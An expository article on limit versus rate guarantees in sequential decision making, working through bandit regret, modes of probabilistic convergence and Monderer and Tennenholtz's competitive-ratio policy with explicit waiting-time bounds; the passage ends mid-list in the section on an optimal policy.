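# Long-run guarantees for sequential decisions: success in the limit versus explicit rates

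## What does a guarantee about the long run promise?

In a sequential decision problem, a decision maker acts repeatedly, sees something of the result each time, and can use what it has seen in later choices. An investor who buys or sells the same fund every day faces such a problem, as does a doctor who must give each new patient one of two treatments. The decision maker usually doesn't know at the start how its actions lead to payoffs, so it has to learn while acting and will make some mistakes early on. Theorems about such problems therefore mostly concern the long run, and they give two kinds of guarantee. A *limit guarantee* is a promise about what happens eventually, for example that the decision maker will act well at almost all stages, with no stated bound on how long this takes. A *rate guarantee* gives an explicit bound, as a function of time, on the number of mistakes or the total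 loss.

### Two arms

The standard small example is a choice between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.5, and both pay 0 otherwise. The player does not know which machine is which and sees only the payoff of the machine just played. Problems of this form are called *bandit problems*, from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the available actions are called *arms*.

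Each round of play is a *stage*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, based on everything observed so far. The *environment* is whatever produces states, observations and payoffs. Here it consists of two fixed payoff probabilities, but environments can be far less regular. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (1997) call the environment Nature and let its state change at every stage according to any rule, including one that depends on every past action.

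The usual measure of loss in a bandit problem is the *pseudo-regret*, the sum over stages of the gap between the best arm's mean payoff and the chosen arm's mean payoff. In the example, each pull of the 0.5 arm adds 0.1 and each pull of the 0.6 arm adds nothing, whatever the machines actually pay. Cowan and Katehakis (2018), in *Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies*, prefer this to the more obvious comparison between the best arm's mean and the money the player actually received, arguing that a player cannot reasonably regret bad luck on an arm, only the decision to pull it. The pseudo-regret is still random, because the payoffs a player sees affect which arms the player pulls later. Its average over all possible runs is the *expected regret*.

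Two simple policies show the difference. A player who alternates between the arms has a pseudo-regret of 50 after 1,000 stages in every run, so the expected regret is also 50. Another player tries each arm ten times and then stays with the one that gave more reward, tossing a coin if they tie. This player settles on the worse arm with probability about 0.33. The pseudo-regret after 1,000 stages is 1 if the player settles on the better arm and 99 otherwise. The expected regret is about 33, which is far from the pseudo-regret of any single run. Cowan and Katehakis look beyond the average for this sort of reason, because an investigator may care more about the run she is in than about all the runs she might have been in.

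### Three choices

Anyone stating a long-run guarantee has to decide what to score, in what probabilistic sense the guarantee holds, and whether to bound the waiting time.

We can score a player by counting *good stages*, meaning stages whose outcome meets a fixed standard, whatever the margin, or by adding up losses. With two arms, the choice makes no difference. Call a stage good when the player pulls the better arm, and let N(T) be the number of good stages among the first T. The pseudo-regret is then 0.1 × (T − N(T)), so a bound on the bad stages is also a bound on the loss. With a third arm that pays 1 with probability 0.1, the two scores can rank players differently. Suppose two players always pull the best arm, except that one pulls the 0.5 arm 100 times and the other pulls the 0.1 arm 30 times. The first has 100 bad stages and loses 10, while the second has only 30 bad stages but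 loses 15. A criterion that uses only the ranking of outcomes, for example by counting good stages, is an *ordinal criterion*.

Guarantees commonly use one of four senses of probability. A statement holds *surely* if it is true in every conceivable run. Suppose a player tries the two arms in turn at stages 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and at all other stages pulls the arm with the higher average payoff so far. This player surely makes at most √T of the scheduled trials in the first T stages, because the schedule does not depend on chance. No similar guarantee about pulls of the better arm holds surely, since the 0.6 arm could conceivably pay 0 every time.

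A statement holds *almost surely* if it has probability one. For example, the 0.6 arm almost surely does not pay zero forever. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff of an arm pulled infinitely often almost surely converges to the arm's mean. The square-number player's averages therefore eventually settle into the right order, after which only scheduled trials can be mistakes, so the share of good stages tends to 1 almost surely. A statement holds *with high probability* if its probability is at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen beforehand. A statement *in expectation* concerns only the average over runs.

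One can convert some of these guarantees into others, but the resulting bounds are weaker. If the pseudo-regret at stage T is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ, then the expected regret is at most B + 0.1δT, because the pseudo-regret grows by at most 0.1 per stage. With δ = 0.01 and a million stages, the runs that exceed B can still add 1,000 to the average. Conversely, because the pseudo-regret is never negative, it reaches ten times its mean with probability at most one in ten.

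The remaining choice is whether to bound the waiting time. If we know only that the share of good stages tends to 1 almost surely, the share may reach 99% within a thousand stages or not before a billion. Cowan and Katehakis construct policies whose pseudo-regret grows as slowly as one likes with probability one, but they mostly recommend against using them because the slow growth may begin only after an impractically long time. They conclude that asymptotic behaviour alone is a poor reason to call a policy good.

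### Ways of converging

"Tends to" has more than one meaning for random quantities. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on agents in very general environments, sets out the standard definitions. A sequence of random quantities X(1), X(2), … converges to X

- *in probability* if, for every ε > 0, the chance that X(t) differs from X by more than ε tends to zero;
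- *in mean* if the average size of the difference between X(t) and X tends to zero;
- *almost surely* if, with probability one, the values that come up in the run converge to X in the ordinary sense.

Almost sure convergence and convergence in mean each imply convergence in probability. If the quantities stay within fixed bounds, convergence in probability also implies convergence in mean.

For a sequence that converges in probability but not almost surely, take a player who happens to favour the better arm but at stage t pulls the other one with probability 1/t, independently of everything else. Let X(t) be 1 if stage t is a mistake and 0 if not. The chance of a mistake tends to zero, so X(t) converges to 0 in probability and, being bounded, also in mean. Now start watching at some stage m. The chance of seeing no mistake up to stage n is

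(1 − 1/m) × (1 − 1/(m+1)) × … × (1 − 1/n) = (m − 1)/n,

which tends to 0 as n grows. However late one starts, another mistake will come with probability one, so X(t) does not settle at 0. If the chance of a mistake at stage t is 1/t² instead, the corresponding product tends to (m − 1)/m. The chance of any mistake at all from stage m on is then exactly 1/m, and almost every run contains only finitely many mistakes.

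The mistakes with probability 1/t are still rare, averaging about 14 in the first million stages, and the share of good stages tends to 1 almost surely. So it matters whether a guarantee concerns each stage or a running average. Leike notes that a policy may make infinitely many bad mistakes under either kind. If its shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in mean, the probability of a bad mistake must tend to zero. If the running average of the shortfall tends to zero almost surely, bad mistakes must take up a share of the time that tends to zero.

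Neither condition implies the other. The square-number player is certain to make a mistake at every second scheduled trial, so the chance of a mistake does not tend to zero, yet the share of good stages tends to 1. A second player shows that the converse also fails. Divide the stages into blocks that double in length (stages 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on). This player spends all of block k on the worse arm with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, and otherwise spends it all on the better arm. The chance of a mistake at a given stage tends to zero slowly, and is still about 5% around the millionth stage. By the same product as before, in almost every run the player spends infinitely many blocks on the worse arm, and at the end of each such block more than half of all stages so far have been bad. The share of good stages converges to 1 in probability and in mean, but not almost surely.

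A sequence can also converge almost surely while its mean does not converge to the same limit. Before the first stage, draw a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Let X(t) = t² if U is less than 1/t, and X(t) = 0 otherwise. With probability 1, U is above 0, and X(t) is then 0 from stage 1/U onwards, so the sequence converges to 0 almost surely. Its mean is t² × 1/t = t, which grows without limit. With t in place of t², the mean would be 1 at every stage.

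The unlucky set of draws must shrink towards a single point here. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, give a similar-looking example in which it does not. Their sequence takes the value 2 on the left half of the interval and 0 elsewhere, then 2 on the right half, then 3 on each third in turn, and so on. The mean is always 1, and the probability of a non-zero value tends to zero. But the region where the value is non-zero sweeps across the whole interval again and again, so every draw falls in it infinitely often, with a higher value on each sweep, and the sequence does not converge almost surely.

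The share of good stages always lies between 0 and 1, so if it tends to 1 almost surely, it also tends to 1 in mean. The same reasoning applies to the pseudo-regret divided by T, which lies between 0 and 0.1 in the running example. The total pseudo-regret has no fixed upper bound as T grows, so one can have a guarantee with probability one without a guarantee on average, or the reverse.

### Two meanings of "qualitative"

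Writers on these subjects use "qualitative" in two senses. Monderer and Tennenholtz call their approach "qualitative (or ordinal)" because its definitions would still make sense if payoffs were only ranked, with no arithmetic on them. Neri, Oliva and Pischke (2026), in *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory*, work on extracting numerical bounds from proofs. For them, the qualitative content of a theorem is the fact that something holds with probability one, without a bound.

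The two senses are independent. For example, Monderer and Tennenholtz give an ordinal result with an explicit rate. They describe a policy under which the payoff falls below the *safety level*, the highest payoff that a single action secures in every state, at no more than n − 1 stages, where n is the number of actions. This holds surely, for every sequence of states. The share of stages at or above the safety level is therefore at least 1 − δ from stage n/δ onwards. With two actions and δ = 0.01, the share is at least 99% from stage 200 onwards.

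Cowan and Katehakis recount a result of Herbert Robbins that has the opposite combination, a limit guarantee for a criterion that is not ordinal. For two arms with unknown payoff distributions, Robbins constructed a policy whose average payoff tends to the better arm's mean with probability one. The average depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order, and the result gives no waiting time.

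### What "almost surely" amounts to

A guarantee with probability one may seem to have no connection with waiting times. In a single fixed environment, however, it is equivalent to a statement about them. Fix a policy and an environment, and let S(T) = N(T)/T be the share of good stages up to stage T. Then the following are equivalent:

- (a) S(T) tends to 1 almost surely.
- (b) For every δ > 0 there is a K such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, S(T) ≥ 1 − δ at every T ≥ K.

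To derive (b) from (a), fix δ and let E(K) be the event that S(T) ≥ 1 − δ for every T ≥ K. These events grow with K, since a larger K imposes the condition at fewer stages. Every run in which S(T) tends to 1 belongs to E(K) for some K, so by (a) the union of these events has probability 1. Group the runs in this union by the first K for which they belong to E(K). The groups do not overlap, so their probabilities sum to 1, and the first K probabilities sum to the probability of E(K). The probability of E(K) therefore tends to 1 as K grows, so it is at least 1 − δ for some K.

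To derive (a) from (b), fix a tolerance ε and let δ be no larger than ε. By (b), with probability at least 1 − δ, the share S(T) is at least 1 − δ from some stage on, and so at least 1 − ε. The event "S(T) is eventually always at least 1 − ε" does not depend on δ, and its probability is at least 1 − δ for every small δ, so its probability is 1. This holds for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each exceptional set has probability zero, and there are countably many of them, so their union also has probability zero. Outside that union S(T) tends to 1, which is (a).

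The same argument works for other sequences. Waudby-Smith, Larsson and Ramdas (2024) state in *Distribution-uniform strong laws of large numbers* that any sequence of random quantities tends to 0 almost surely exactly when, for every ε, the chance of a deviation of ε or more at some stage from m on tends to 0 as m grows. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) contains the same statement in a study of a particular bandit policy. Neri, Oliva and Pischke use separate numbers for the tolerance and the chance of failure, but a single δ can serve as both, since one can take the smaller of the two.

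In (b), "at every T ≥ K" is inside the probability, so the bound must hold at all these times in the same run. A weaker condition would require only that, for each T ≥ K separately, the share is at least 1 − δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is convergence in probability, and the player with the doubling blocks satisfies it. That player fails (b) because in almost every run some later block pulls the share below one half.

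For the player whose chance of a mistake at stage t is 1/t², we can calculate K. The chance of any mistake from stage m on is 1/m, so with probability at least 1 − δ the player makes no mistakes from stage 1/δ on. The player makes fewer than 1/δ mistakes before then, and these are less than a share δ of the first T stages when T is at least 1/δ². So K = 1/δ² is enough, which is 10,000 stages for δ = 0.01.

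### What a stated rate adds

In statement (b), K is chosen after the environment, so it may differ between environments, and the player does not know which environment this is. The proof also gives no way to calculate K, since it shows only that the probabilities of the events E(K) rise to 1, not how fast. In a rate guarantee, K is chosen before the environment. For every δ there is a K that can be calculated in advance and works for every environment in some stated class. Monderer and Tennenholtz build this order into their definition of a good policy, which requires a single K to work for every payoff function and every strategy of Nature.

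The change of order makes the guarantee stronger. Consider an arm that pays m with probability 1/m and 0 otherwise. For every m, its mean payoff is 1 and the average payoff over repeated pulls converges to 1 almost surely. By the argument above, for each m and every δ there is a K that works, but no single K works for all m. Given any K, let m be 100K. Then with probability at least 0.99 the first K pulls all pay nothing, and their average is 0 instead of 1. The same difficulty arises without chance. *The pointwise ergodic theorem on finitely additive spaces* (2025) gives the standard illustration, the class of monotone sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. Every such sequence converges, but there is no common rate, because a sequence can stay at 0 until an arbitrarily late stage and be 1 from then on.

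Some classes do have a common K. In 1951, Kai Lai Chung proved that the law of large numbers holds with one K for a whole family of payoff distributions if very large payoffs contribute little to the mean, uniformly over the family. Waudby-Smith and colleagues build on this theorem and show that a version of the condition, with payoffs measured from their mean, is necessary as well as sufficient. The arms with rare jackpots violate it, because for large m almost the entire mean comes from one enormous payoff. Arms that pay only 0 or 1 satisfy it. For these arms, a standard exponential bound shows that, whatever the arm's mean, with probability at least 0.95 its average payoff stays within 0.05 of that mean at every pull from the 1,800th on. This is enough to tell a 0.6 arm from a 0.5 arm if the player keeps pulling both, but it does not yet give a guarantee for a good policy.

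Chung's condition ensures that one K works for the whole class, but finding its value takes a further calculation. Even for a single sequence, that calculation can be impossible. Neri and Powell point to monotone sequences of fractions, due to the logician Ernst Specker, for which no algorithm can compute K from the tolerance. These sequences still converge in the ordinary sense, so a K exists for every tolerance.

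Rate guarantees also differ in what they bound. A *PAC bound* (for "probably approximately correct") limits, with probability at least 1 − δ, how many times a policy falls short by more than a given ε. Leike notes that PAC results typically require a waiting time that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, which is impossible in fully general environments. For bandits, Cowan and Katehakis quote a common form that bounds the expected regret after n stages, for every n, by one constant times the logarithm of n plus another constant. The bound is an explicit function of time, but its constants depend on the unknown payoff distributions, typically through the gap between the arms. If the player knows beforehand that the arms differ by at least 0.1, such a bound can give a figure for the loss after a thousand stages. Without a known minimum gap, the player knows that the expected regret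 grows at most logarithmically but can't calculate a numerical limit on it.

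## Can one policy act well at almost all stages in any environment?

The usual bounds for bandit problems depend on payoff distributions that the player does not know. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove a bound whose waiting time depends only on the number of actions, the number of states and a tolerance δ. It holds even if Nature chooses the states arbitrarily. No policy has this guarantee unless the player randomises and learns the state after each stage.

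### The model

There are finitely many actions and states. A fixed payoff function u assigns a positive number u(a, s) to every action a and state s. At each stage Nature picks a state, the player picks an action without seeing that state, and the player receives the corresponding payoff. The player knows the actions and states but not the payoffs. Knowing an upper bound on the number of states, instead of the states themselves, would also be enough.

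Nature's rule for choosing states may depend on the payoff function as well as on the past. The only restriction is that Nature must pick the current state without seeing the player's current action. The player puts no probabilities on the payoffs or the states, which is what the authors mean by "non-Bayesian".

Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of Bob, newly married, who makes either tea or coffee every evening before his wife comes home. Her reaction depends on her mood, which he cannot predict, and he does not yet know how she reacts to each drink in each mood. Under *perfect monitoring*, Bob afterwards learns both the state (whether she came home happy, sad or nervous) and the payoff (what she thinks of the drink). Under *imperfect monitoring*, he learns only the payoff, for example "thanks" or "that's terrible".

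### The competitive ratio

To count good stages, we need a standard for a single stage. Monderer and Tennenholtz use the *competitive ratio*. Let M(s) be the highest payoff that any action gives in state s. The ratio of action a in state s is

c(a, s) = M(s) / u(a, s),

which is 1 if a is the best action in that state and larger otherwise. An action's score c(a) is its ratio in its worst state, and the competitive ratio CR of the problem is the lowest score of any action. A player who uses an action with this score always gets at least 1/CR of what the best action would have paid in the same state. No single action secures a larger fraction.

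The following payoffs come from one of the paper's examples.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Action 2 | 30 | 2 |

Action 1 scores 30, its ratio in state 1, where action 2 would have yielded 30 times as much. Action 2 scores 5, its ratio in state 2. CR is therefore 5, and action 2 is the competitive-ratio action.

A stage is good if its ratio is at most CR. The ratio depends on the outcome, so a stage can be good even if the player used the "wrong" action. In the example, action 1 in state 2 has ratio 1, so it counts as good. The only bad outcome is action 1 in state 1.

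Using differences instead of ratios gives the minimax regret criterion. Monderer and Tennenholtz remark that their results also apply to this criterion, and *Rational Competitive Analysis* uses this additive version to extend the approach to settings with several rational agents.

The competitive ratio depends only on the worst state, not on how often each state occurs, so it is a poor standard for some problems. For example, suppose the two slot machines with winning probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 pay 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, since payoffs must be positive. A state specifies whether each machine would win. For each machine, there is a state in which it loses and the other wins, so both have a score of 2. Since no outcome has a higher ratio, every stage is good whichever machine the player uses. The authors acknowledge that in bandit problems their policy does poorly compared with policies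 designed for those problems.

### The criterion and the theorem

A policy is *δ-optimal* if there is an integer K such that, for every payoff function and every strategy of Nature, the number N(T) of good stages among the first T satisfies

P( N(T) ≥ (1 − δ)T for every T ≥ K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A policy is *optimal* if it is δ-optimal for every δ > 0.

Under perfect monitoring, there is a δ-optimal policy for every δ > 0 (Theorem 3.1 of the paper), and K can be a polynomial in n and 1/δ, where n is the larger of the number of actions and the number of states. The proof constructs such a policy.

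1. The player keeps a table with one cell for each action and state. All cells are blank at first. After each stage the player writes the payoff into the cell for that action and state.
2. Each filled cell has a provisional ratio, the highest payoff recorded so far in that state divided by the payoff in the cell. A blank cell has provisional ratio 1, the best possible value.
3. An action is *temporarily good* if its worst provisional ratio is as low as that of any other action.
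4. At each stage, with probability 1 − δ/8, the player picks at random among the temporarily good actions. With probability δ/8, the player explores, picking at random among all actions.

Suppose the player uses this policy with δ = 0.1 on the payoffs above, and Nature starts with state 2. Both actions are temporarily good at first, so the player soon tries both and records 10 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. Action 2 then has a provisional ratio of 5, so only action 1 is temporarily good. When Nature switches to state 1, action 1 yields 1, but its provisional ratio stays at 1 because the cell for action 2 in state 1 is still blank. Every further use of action 1 in state 1 is a bad stage, but the player cannot tell this from the table.

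Only exploration ends the run of bad stages. At each stage, the player explores with probability 1/80 and then picks action 2 with probability 1/2, so the run ends with probability 1/160. When it ends, the player records 30. Action 1 now has a provisional ratio of 30, and action 2 is the only temporarily good action from then on.

### Why the policy works

In the proof, the player explores in at most a fraction δ/4 of the stages, which leaves a fraction 3δ/4 for bad stages in which the player is not exploring.

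The exploration stages are like independent tosses of a biased coin. By the Chernoff bound, a standard exponential bound on such counts, the chance that more than a share δ/4 of the first T stages are exploratory is at most exp(−δ²T/128). The guarantee has to hold at all T ≥ K in the same run, so one adds up these chances over every T from K on. The sum is at most

(128/δ²) × exp(−δ²(K − 1)/128),

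which is less than δ/2 once K − 1 exceeds (128/δ²) ln(256/δ³).

The argument for the remaining bad stages uses the fact that a provisional ratio never exceeds the true ratio, because the payoff is compared with those of fewer actions. The competitive-ratio action therefore never has a provisional ratio above CR, and any action whose provisional ratio is above CR cannot be temporarily good. The argument works even if the player does not know CR.

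Suppose that action a has a ratio above CR in state s, and let b be the best action in s. In every run, once the player has seen both a and b in s, the provisional ratio of a there equals its true ratio. Since that ratio is above CR, the player from then on uses a in s only when exploring.

The remaining step is to bound the time until the player tries b in state s. Each time s occurs, the player picks b with probability at least δ/(8n), so the chance of not picking b at any of the first m occurrences is at most (1 − δ/(8n))^m. If a has caused m bad stages in state s outside exploration, with m at least 2, the player cannot have picked b at any of those m occurrences.

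There are at most n² pairs of an action and a state. If the number of bad stages outside exploration ever reaches 3δK/4, at least one pair accounts for at least 3δK/(4n²) of them. When K is large enough, the probabilities of this happening for each pair add up to less than δ/2. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad stages up to any T ≥ K is at most δT/4 + 3δK/4, which is at most δT.

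### How long is the waiting time?

The two parts of the proof each require a minimum K:

- K₁ = (128/δ²) ln(256/δ³), to control the amount of exploration;
- K₂ = [n²(8n/δ + 1) ln(2n²/δ) + 1] / (3δ/4), to control the other bad stages.

The theorem's K is the larger of the two plus 2, rounded up. Here are some values.

| n | δ | K₁ | K₂ | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 159,000 | 38,000 | 159,000 |
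| 10 | 0.1 | 159,000 | 8.1 million | 8.1 million |
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.8 million | 5.7 million | 24.8 million |
| 10 | 0.01 | 24.8 million | 1.06 billion | 1.06 billion |

These formulas are from the journal version. In an earlier working paper, Monderer and Tennenholtz had 1 − 3δ/4 instead of 3δ/4 in the denominator of K₂. That would give only about 658,000 for n = 10 and δ = 0.1, but the argument does not support that denominator.

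The payoffs do not appear in the formulas because a single observation reveals the exact payoff in a cell, whether one action is better than another by a factor of 1.01 or 100. In a bandit problem, by contrast, the player has to estimate means from noisy payoffs, which takes longer when the means are closer together.

The values of K are upper bounds and can be far too high for a particular problem. In the two-by-two example, the player is unlikely to miss action 2 in state 1 for long. With probability about 95%, there are at most 480 bad stages outside exploration, while the proof allows about 12,000.

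### Why the player has to randomise

A competitive-ratio action is a single fixed action, so a player who knew the payoffs would not need to randomise. The player needs randomness to learn the payoffs. To prove this, Monderer and Tennenholtz compare the problem above with a second one in which the 10 and the 30 are swapped.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 2 |

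In the second problem, action 1 has score 10 and action 2 has score 15. Action 1 attains the competitive ratio, which is 10.

If the player uses a deterministic policy, Nature can predict each action and choose state 1 when the next action is 1 and state 2 when it is 2. The player sees only payoffs of 1 and 2, which are the same in both problems, and so acts identically in both.

| Outcome | First problem (CR = 5) | Second problem (CR = 10) |
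|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in state 1 | ratio 30, bad | ratio 10, good |
| Action 2 in state 2 | ratio 5, good | ratio 15, bad |

Each of the T stages is good in exactly one of the two problems, so at least one problem has at most T/2 good stages. This rules out δ-optimality for every δ below 1/2, though the paper states the result only for δ below 1/4.

This works even if Nature chooses all the states before the first stage, because the whole run follows from the policy. A randomising player escapes because Nature has to choose each state before the player randomises. Whenever state 1 occurs, there is some chance that the player uses action 2 and fills the missing cell.

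### What the player has to observe

Randomising is not enough under imperfect monitoring. The paper's second example again consists of two problems that look the same to the player. Monderer and Tennenholtz use letters instead of specific numbers, and the numbers below satisfy their conditions.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, both problems | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Action 2, first problem | 25 | 5 | 1 |
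| Action 2, second problem | 5 | 1 | 25 |

In the first problem, action 1 always yields twice as much as action 2. CR is 1, and a stage is good only if the player uses action 1. In the second problem, action 1 has ratio 12.5 in state 3, and action 2 has ratio 10 in states 1 and 2. CR is 10, and action 2 attains it.

If Nature draws each state with probability 1/3, independently at every stage, then in both problems action 1 pays 50, 10 or 2 and action 2 pays 25, 5 or 1, each with equal probability. A player who sees only payoffs cannot tell the problems apart, even knowing exactly how Nature draws the states.

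With high probability, a δ-optimal policy must use action 1 in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the stages in the first problem. It must then do the same in the second problem, where action 1 is bad in state 3. About a third of the stages where it uses action 1 fall in that state, so it acts badly in at least about (1 − δ)/3 of all stages. This exceeds δ whenever δ is below 1/4, so no δ-optimal policy exists for such δ.

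The player cannot match up payoffs from different actions. After seeing 50 at one stage and 5 at another, the player does not know whether the state was the same. Several players who act at the same time can overcome this problem. In *Dynamic non-Bayesian decision making in multi-agent systems*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999) consider a group of agents who coordinate fully and share their experience. Each agent's payoff depends only on the state and that agent's own action. An efficient randomised policy reaches the competitive ratio for all agents at almost all stages, with probability as high as desired, even under imperfect monitoring. Deterministic policies still fail, even under perfect monitoring.

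The example suggests why having more than one agent helps. If one agent uses action 1 and another uses action 2 at the same stage, together they see 50 and 25 in the first problem, and 50 and 5 in the second, so one such stage is enough to tell the problems apart.

Changing the standard also removes the difficulty. The safety-level policy mentioned earlier is deterministic and works under imperfect monitoring. The player tries each action once, then at each later stage uses the action whose lowest payoff so far is highest. A safety-level action never yields less than the safety level v. If another action ever yields less than v, its lowest payoff is below that of the safety-level action, so the player never uses it again. Each of the other actions can therefore fall short at most once, which limits the policy to at most n − 1 shortfalls, where n is here the number of actions.

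In the three-state example, action 1 always yields at least 2 in both problems, while action 2 sometimes yields 1. The safety level is 2 in both problems, and action 1 secures it. The player does not need to know which problem it is, because the safety level depends on each action's possible payoffs and not on which payoffs occur together in the same state.

A player who cares about average payoff can often secure more by randomising. In the first two-by-two problem the safety level is 2, but a player who uses action 1 with probability 28/37 has an expected payoff of about 8.05 in either state. This is the *probabilistic safety level*. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, give an algorithm that approaches it in polynomial time under perfect monitoring, when the player knows the highest possible payoff. The player assumes that every blank cell has this maximum payoff and acts optimally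 on that assumption. Either the expected payoff is then close to the probabilistic safety level, or the player has a reasonable chance of filling a blank cell. Nature can keep some cells blank forever, but only by letting the player do well in the others. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that earlier algorithms for such games, by Baños and Megiddo, had been proved only to converge in the limit.

### How ordinal is the criterion?

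Like the safety-level result, Theorem 3.1 gives an explicit rate in terms of the number of stages, not the size of any loss. Once the standard for a good stage is fixed, N(T) can be found by counting stages, without any arithmetic on payoffs.

Setting the standard by the safety level requires only a ranking of the payoffs, but setting it by the competitive ratio requires more. Lowering the payoff of 25 to 19 in the second three-state problem keeps the payoffs in the same order, but the score of action 1 falls from 12.5 to 9.5 while that of action 2 stays at 10, so action 1 becomes the competitive-ratio action.

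The paper's ordinal version therefore supplements the ranking of payoffs with a *regret function*, which assigns a level of regret to receiving one outcome when another was available. These levels also need only an order, such as "none", "slight" and "serious". An action's regret in a state is its highest level of regret compared with any other action there, and its overall regret is the highest over all states. The player looks for the action with the lowest overall regret. Monderer and Tennenholtz state that their results adapt to this version, which involves no ratios or sums of payoffs. The player must still be able to judge whether missing out on one outcome is worse than missing out on another.

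### Environments that react to the player

The published proof of Theorem 3.1 is for a fixed list of states. To extend it to every strategy of Nature, Monderer and Tennenholtz argue that a policy that meets the criterion for every fixed list also meets it conditional on whatever list comes up, and therefore overall.

This step is valid if Nature's choices don't depend on the player's actions. If they do, the states carry information about past actions. For example, suppose Nature copies the player's last action, choosing state 1 after action 1 and state 2 after action 2. Given the whole list of states, the player's actions are then no longer random, so the guarantee for a fixed list doesn't apply.

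The step fails for some policies. One example, with two actions and two states, modifies a 0.05-optimal policy for fixed lists. The player chooses the first ten actions by tossing a fair coin, then watches the states at stages 11 to 20. If the state numbers match the action numbers in order, the player uses action 1 forever. Otherwise the player starts the 0.05-optimal policy at stage 21. Against any fixed list, a match has probability 1/1,024, so the new policy is still 0.1-optimal for such lists, with a suitable K. But Nature can copy the first ten actions at stages 11 to 20 and then stay in state 1. With the payoffs of the first two-by-two problem, every stage from 21 on is then bad.

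The theorem still holds with the same K, because each part of its proof also works conditionally on the past. The player decides whether to explore independently of the history and of Nature's choice of the current state. The argument for dropping bad actions holds in every run. Whenever Nature chooses state s, the player picks the best action there with probability at least δ/(8n), whatever the history, so the probability of missing it m times is still at most (1 − δ/(8n))^m. The proof should also add the probabilities of the two kinds of failure directly. The published version instead bounds the second probability conditional on there not being too much exploration, and that condition slightly lowers the probability of exploring.

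Some concentration bounds for more complicated counts do not require independence. *Faster Dynamic (Δ+1)-Coloring Against Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) states a Chernoff bound that needs only a limit on each term's expected value given the past. *The Multiplicative Version of Azuma's Inequality, with an Application to Contention Analysis* (2021) proves a related bound in which an adaptive adversary sets the limits as the process unfolds.

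The same step has caused an error in work on bandit problems with arbitrarily changing costs, where regret is measured against the best single arm in hindsight. Dani and Hayes (2006), in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that an earlier paper wrongly extended a bound of order √T on the expected regret of the algorithm Exp3 to costs that react to the player. They construct reactive costs for which Exp3's expected regret is at least of order T^(2/3). Even with two arms and two rounds, reactive costs can force an expected regret of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for costs that do not react. Their own algorithm, Accounts, achieves expected regret of order √T against reactive costs, up to factors that depend on the number of arms.

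For some policies, analysing fixed sequences is enough. A lemma in the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* extends regret bounds from fixed sequences to opponents that react, provided the forecaster's action probabilities depend on past outcomes but not on its own earlier random draws. Monderer and Tennenholtz's policy does not meet this condition, because the player's earlier random choices determine which cells are blank.

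Even where the guarantee holds, it implies little about payoffs in an environment that reacts to the player's actions. Suppose that action 1 yields 20 in a rich state and 2 in a poor state, while action 2 yields 10 and 1. Action 1 is better in both states, so CR is 1 and only stages with action 1 are good. Now suppose that the state becomes poor after each use of action 1 and rich after each use of action 2. After the first stage, a player who always uses action 1 gets 2 per stage, even though every stage is good, while a player who always uses action 2 gets 10 per stage with no good stages.

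The criterion compares actions within the state that occurred and ignores their effect on later states. Ordinary regret has the same limitation, and *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary adapts. The paper proposes *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with the loss another sequence of actions would have produced, given how the adversary would have reacted to those actions. It proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary, though such guarantees exist if the adversary has bounded memory.

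### One policy for every tolerance

The policy in Theorem 3.1 depends on δ. It explores with probability δ/8 forever, so its share of good stages need not tend to 1. By Corollary 3.2, there is also an optimal policy, which meets the criterion for every δ at once.

To construct the policy, Monderer and Tennenholtz use tolerances δ₁, δ₂, … that decrease to zero. In block m the player uses a δ_m/2-optimal policy for K_m stages, where K_m is large enough for that policy's guarantee to apply from stage K_m on. Each block must also be long compared with all earlier blocks together, with K_{m+1} ≥ 2(K₁ + … + K_m)/δ_m. These conditions are not sufficient for the result, although Monderer and Tennenholtz say it is easy to verify from them.

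The guarantee for a block applies only from its last stage, and the share of good stages can fall sharply before then. Suppose P stages have passed when a new block begins, and the block's tolerance is 1/P, which the conditions allow. The player starts again with a blank table. In the first two-by-two problem, Nature can show state 2 for 20 stages, so that action 1 almost certainly looks best, and then switch to state 1. After the switch, the player finds action 2 in state 1 with probability 1/(32P) per stage. With probability about 97%, the bad run lasts more than P stages, and by then about half of all stages have been bad. The same can happen in every later block.

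The failure probabilities are a second problem. If δ_m = 1/m, the guarantee allows block m to fail with probability 1/(2m). These probabilities sum to infinity, so if the failures are independent, then with probability one infinitely many blocks fail. Each block is longer than all earlier blocks combined, so the share of good stages does not tend to 1. The player with the doubling blocks failed to converge almost surely for the same reason.

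Both problems disappear with a different schedule. Let δ_m = 2^(−m), let the policy in block m be δ_m-optimal with waiting time K_m, and give block m a length L_m that is at least

- K_m,
- K_{m+1}/δ_m, so that the block is long compared with the next policy's waiting time, and
- (L₁ + … + L_{m−1})/δ_m, so that it is long compared with the past.

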